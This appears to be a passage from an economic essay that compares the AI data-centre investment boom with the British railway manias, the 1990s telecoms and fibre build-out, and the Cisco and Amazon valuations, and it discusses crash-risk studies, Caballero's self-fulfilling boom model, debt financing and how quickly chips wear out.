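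By September Van Nieuwerburgh had raised the AI figure to 3.63% of GDP a year, or $10.3 trillion over the eight years, mainly because he included $2.8 trillion of spending on data centres that open after 2032. He expects companies to finish 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt. That comes to $7.5 trillion, less than the $8.2 trillion in his March draft.

Van Nieuwerburgh also revised the historical figures. His September draft puts railway investment at 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890 and telecoms at 1.10%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). He has said that he assembled these figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, which are the data centre's equivalent of locomotives.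 Computing equipment is about two thirds of the cost, so without it the September projection falls to about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure. That comparison understates AI investment relative to railways, because rolling stock was a much smaller share of a railway's cost than chips are of a data centre's.

The AI figures given so far are all projections. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, measures actual spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Part of that would have happened anyway. Spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Even on the larger measure, spending would have to rise to match the September projection. If 2025 and 2026 together average 2.5% of GDP, the next six years must average 4% to bring the whole period up to 3.63%.

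Furman's figure is for one moment in a boom that is still growing, so it should be compared with the peaks of earlier booms, which were far above their averages. Railway investment in Britain reached 7% of GDP in the 1840s, half of all the country's investment, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. In *Financed Like Utilities*, the newsletter writer vedanjanam puts the American railway peak of the 1880s near 6%, more than twice Van Nieuwerburgh's average for the period. American telecoms companies invested $121 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of GDP. As a share of GDP, AI spending has passed the telecoms peak but is less than half of either railway peak.

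### British railways in the 1840s

In June 1845 the Board of Trade, the government department that examined railway plans, was considering more than 8,000 miles of new line, four times the length of the existing network. The nearly 1,200 schemes would have cost over £560 million, more than the country's yearly income, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Railway Bubble vs. the AI Bubble* (2025).

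If investors wanted a 10% annual return and running the trains took 40% of receipts, the new lines would have had to collect about £93 million a year, more than a sixth of national income. Existing railways collected about £6 million in 1845. Each new mile would have had to earn nearly four times as much as an existing mile, although the first companies had already taken many of the busiest routes. Even at a 5% return, each new mile would have needed almost twice the receipts of an existing one.

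About a third of the railway lines that Parliament authorised were never built. By 1850 investors had put about £240 million into British railways, which on the same assumptions needed £40 million in yearly receipts. The railways took in about £13 million, enough for a return of just over 3%.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors in the Railway Mania, who included Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, had trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short. He considers the episode a convincing demonstration that markets can ignore available information. The best-known public warning was Arthur Smith's pamphlet *The Bubble of the Age*. Many people credit it with deflating the boom, but it appeared in 1848, three years after the rush of applications. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, recounts that it also wrongly claimed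 railways were making no profits at all.

In an earlier boom, in the 1830s, British investors put about 14% of a year's GDP into railways, a share comparable to $2 trillion for the United States in 2010. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors.

During the first railway boom, in the mid-1830s, a sceptic had little data for testing revenue forecasts. The first railway between two large cities had opened in 1830, and nobody knew how many people would travel once travel became fast and cheap. By the second boom, in 1845, companies had years of receipts from some 2,000 miles of line, so analysts could test each new scheme's forecast much more reliably. The evidence on AI is somewhere between the two. Customers' payments are on record, but they have grown so quickly that last year's receipts are a poor guide to next year's.

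### Internet traffic in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, managers at UUNET, the internet business of the phone company WorldCom, told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Telecoms companies used such claims to justify laying fibre-optic cable, and listed American providers nearly tripled their yearly investment between 1995 and 2000.

The dot-com-era claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implies that traffic grew 12.6-fold in a year. If the number of users doubled each year, the average user would have had to move 6.3 times as much data every year. Someone who started at half an hour a day on a telephone modem would have needed to be online day and night after little more than two years. Faster connections could have postponed that limit, but few homes had them. The claim was therefore inconsistent with the time and equipment customers had.

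Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in 1998 that internet traffic was doubling about once a year. At that rate, traffic grows 32-fold in five years, compared with more than 300,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. They published their estimate about two years before spending peaked, but telecoms companies kept building. By 2002 American telecoms companies were using only about 3% of their fibre.

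An investor who believed the estimate and sold technology shares at the end of 1998 would have seemed wrong at first but been right in the end. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, more than doubled by March 2000, then fell to about half its end-of-1998 level.

### Cisco in March 2000

Cisco made the equipment that directs traffic across the internet and, like Nvidia, supplied the companies building the infrastructure. On 27 March 2000 investors valued it at about $555 billion, more than any other company in the world. Its revenue that fiscal year was $18.9 billion. For investors to earn 12% a year by selling after ten years at 25 times profit, Cisco would have needed $276 billion of revenue in 2010, assuming a 25% profit margin. The same assumptions gave $870 billion of revenue for Anthropic in 2036.

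To justify its share price, Cisco would have had to increase its sales by 31% a year for ten years. Its revenue rose by 56% in 2000, which made that look possible, but its customers' budgets made it look much harder. American listed telecoms providers invested $121 billion in 2000, the peak of their boom, and Cisco's share price implied annual sales of more than twice that after ten years. Cisco also sold abroad and to ordinary businesses, but telecoms companies would still have had to keep increasing their spending for years after their networks were mostly idle.

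In fiscal 2010 Cisco's revenue was $40 billion and its profit was $7.8 billion, almost three times its profit in 2000, but its shares had lost about 70% of their value. They did not close above their March 2000 price until December 2025, almost 26 years later. Consumer prices had nearly doubled by then, so the shares, before dividends, were still worth only about half as much in real terms.

Amazon would have failed the same check. At the end of 1999 it was worth about $26 billion and had revenue of $1.6 billion. With a retailer's margin of 4% and the other assumptions unchanged, its price implied revenue of $81 billion in 2009. Its actual revenue that year was $24.5 billion, less than a third of that. Its shares rose about 75% over the ten years, well short of 12% a year, and they rose that much only because buyers in 2009 were paying over 60 times its profit.

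| Company and date | Yearly revenue then | Revenue the price implied ten years later | Growth needed | Growth achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, end of 1999 | $1.6 billion | $81 billion | 49-fold | 15-fold |
| Cisco, March 2000 | $18.9 billion | $276 billion | 15-fold | 2-fold |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $68 billion | $870 billion | 13-fold | not yet known |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | $463 billion | $580 billion | 1.25-fold | not yet known |

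The check was right about Amazon's first decade, but shareholders who held on have since made many times their money, largely from a cloud business that Amazon did not have in 1999. No calculation from bookselling margins could have included that business. The check identifies prices that only extraordinary success would justify, and a few companies achieve it, so an investor who followed the check would have avoided Cisco but also missed Amazon.

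Anthropic's price implies almost as much growth as Cisco's did, and the revenue target implied by each is about 0.4% of world output in the year it falls due. Anthropic has been growing far faster than Cisco was, however. Nvidia's price implies little growth, but it depends on customers continuing to buy at today's scale. Cisco's customers cut back, and its quarterly revenue fell by about a third during 2001. It wrote off $2.2 billion of parts ordered for sales that never came. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments.

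### How often steep rises end in a crash

In a 2019 paper, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested how well a steep rise in an industry's share prices predicts a crash. They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. The chance of such a crash was about one in five after gains of 50% and about four in five after gains of 150%.

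Average returns after the steep rises were still not unusually low, because many of the other industries kept rising. If half of a group falls by 40% and half gains 60%, the average return is still 10%. A steep rise is therefore a sign of higher crash risk but a poor reason to expect a loss. Wang and Chen add that crashes were more likely when prices were volatile and companies were selling many new shares. Anthropic's record share sale fits the second condition.

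The crash risk this method gives for AI depends on the starting date. Furman calculates that seven companies behind the buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT appeared, while the rest of the American market rose by about half. Spread evenly over four years, a tripling is a gain of about 73% every two years, some 50 points above the rest of the market. That is close to the gains in the group where one industry in five crashed. But much of the gain came in bursts, and a calculation that started just before a burst would give a higher risk. Nvidia fell by about 37% between 30 October and 20 November, nearly the fall that counts as a crash for an industry.

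Pastor and Veronesi explain how prices can rise and fall like this without anyone making a mistake. Uncertainty about a young technology's growth raises its share prices. Once its risk has spread to the whole economy, investors demand a higher return, which lowers prices. The pattern appears in hindsight around technologies that succeeded, because news about them was better than investors had expected. Pastor and Veronesi found it in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000.

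Data centres show an early sign of the same shift. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that shares in companies that own data centres now move by about 1% when the American stock market moves by 1%, up from about 0.5% in earlier years. If investors want an extra five percentage points a year for holding the average share, they would now want 2.5 points more than before for holding these. For a company priced at 25 times next year's cash flow, that increase would cut the price by 38%, even with revenue forecasts unchanged.

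Wang and Chen's study of AI, published in May 2026, combines several of these methods. One tests for explosive prices. The next change in an ordinary share price does not depend on its current level, while an explosive price rises faster the higher it gets. Statisticians have found explosive prices in the Nasdaq's rise in the 1990s. The test cannot distinguish a bubble from a company whose revenue is also growing explosively, which is a serious limitation when applying it to Anthropic. Other methods compare prices with estimated cash flows, or measure enthusiasm in the news and on social media.

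The study concludes that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It finds signs of a bubble mainly in private labs, companies whose products add little to someone else's model, and speculative data-centre projects. It considers leading chipmakers' valuations better supported because these companies have real sales and high margins. These conclusions rest largely on a review of company results and earlier research, and the paper proposes its combined set of tests mainly for others to carry out. Investors have since moved in the opposite direction, bidding up Anthropic, which is no longer private, and marking down Nvidia. These moves don't refute the study, which assesses underlying value rather than short-term price changes.

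### Caballero's self-fulfilling boom

All these methods compare prices with cash flows and assume that the prices do not affect the cash flows. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which high prices help create the cash flows that justify them.

In an ordinary economy, each extra machine earns less than the last because there are too few people to work with it. In Caballero's model, AI equipment can do people's tasks, so adding it is like adding workers and machines together. Its return stays flat through a long period of investment, until data, computing or companies' capacity to reorganise sets a limit. A growing share of income goes to the owners of the equipment. As they get richer, they save a larger part of their income, and the more they want to save, the lower the return they accept.

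Suppose, using invented figures, that equipment loses 10% of its value each year and AI equipment earns 16% a year over the flat stretch, leaving out the cost of installing it.

| Owners' wealth | Return owners demand | What equipment must earn | Does building AI pay at 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8% | 18% | No |
| Large | 4% | 14% | Yes |

Both rows describe an economy that can stay as it is. Nobody builds AI if owners are not rich, so they do not become rich, while owners who are already rich keep the AI they have built, which keeps them rich.

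Share prices can move the economy from the first row to the second. Suppose investors come to believe in the richer future. They pay more for companies than it would cost to replace their equipment, so companies build. Owners become wealthier, demand a lower return and so justify the prices they started with. Caballero writes the growth of capital as:

Growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here q is the market value of the equipment divided by its replacement cost, ψ is how strongly investment responds to q, and δ is the share of its value that the equipment loses each year. With ψ at 0.5 and δ at 10%, capital grows by about 10% a year when q is 1.5 and shrinks by 10% a year when q is 1.

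If investors lose confidence halfway, perhaps only because they think others will, q falls and building stops. The equipment wears out, the owners never become rich enough to accept a low return, and the economy slides back to the first row. The pessimism is self-fulfilling, even if nothing about the technology changes.

Some changes remove one of the outcomes. In the example, if new chips make old ones obsolete faster, so that equipment loses 13% of its value each year instead of 10%, it must earn 17% even when owners are rich. AI equipment earns only 16%, so the richer outcome no longer exists and the boom cannot end well however confident investors are. Government borrowing that uses up savings, or higher interest on AI companies' debt, has the same effect. If AI equipment instead earned 19%, building would be profitable even when owners were poor, and a loss of confidence could no longer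 reverse the boom.

Prices on the optimistic path are not a bubble as defined above, because buyers can reasonably expect the cash flows. But that expectation is reasonable only as long as others share it, so the usual test of comparing price with cash flow does not settle the matter. Caballero calls his paper "a possibility argument" and does not claim that today's prices and spending fit the model, which also assumes that workers save nothing and investors face no risk. The model is mainly useful here for showing that share prices and building plans can be the same in an economy on its way to the richer outcome and in one about to turn back.

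### Profits, debt and short-lived equipment

The companies at the centre of this boom earn far more than their predecessors did. Cisco traded at about 208 times its annual profit in March 2000, while Nvidia traded at 13 times on 19 November 2026. Most of the cloud providers also have large profits from older businesses. If AI revenue disappoints, their shareholders will lose money on chips, but the companies should survive. The labs and the smaller AI clouds are more like the telecoms start-ups of the 1990s, which had no other income.

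The boom also began with much less debt. Until late 2025, the major AI companies paid for their spending almost entirely out of retained earnings, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. The five largest now borrow or rent as well. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their capital spending at $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and over $800 billion in 2026, when it should exceed their operating cash flow for the first time.

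Debt matters because lenders, unlike shareholders, usually cannot wait for customers to arrive. Hundreds of American railways went bankrupt in the panics of 1873 and 1893, according to vedanjanam, although the traffic eventually came. Some data centre projects now rely heavily on debt. Borrowed money pays for about 90% of the one Meta will rent in Louisiana, whereas Meta's own debt was about 4% of its assets at market value at the end of 2025. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year lease, but it must then pay the difference if the building sells for less than a guaranteed amount. Its shareholders therefore still carry much of the risk, even though that risk is not included in the company's reported debts.

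Railway track stayed useful for decades after its first owners failed. After the Panic of 1873 stronger companies took over weaker ones, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Buyers of bankrupt fibre networks also got cheap, long-lasting capacity. A buyer of a bankrupt data centre would get a building and power connection that have years of use left and make up about a third of the original cost, but the chips would be ageing quickly.

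If chips last five years and buildings last twenty, about half the value of eight years of steady AI spending would have worn out by the end of the eighth year. The same pattern of spending on railway track that lasts fifty years would have lost less than a tenth of its value. Overbuilding AI would therefore leave less behind for users than overbuilding railways did. A chip glut would also end sooner than a fibre glut, because surplus chips wear out within about five years, while unused fibre can hold prices down for much longer. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be a more lasting legacy, since anyone can keep using and improving them after the company that trained them is gone.

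A crash could also do less damage to jobs and output than the size of the spending suggests. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh attributes nearly all American growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI investment, but he does not subtract imports. Furman assumes that companies import about three quarters of what they buy for the buildout. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, he finds that the buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, and that the rise in share prices has roughly doubled that effect because shareholders who feel richer spend more. If both effects disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession.

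Furman presents this as the result of one model. In that model, people base their expectations on past patterns, and a fall in prices roughly reverses the effects of a rise, only faster. The model therefore leaves out the kind of crash Caballero describes, in which investors stop building because they expect others to stop.
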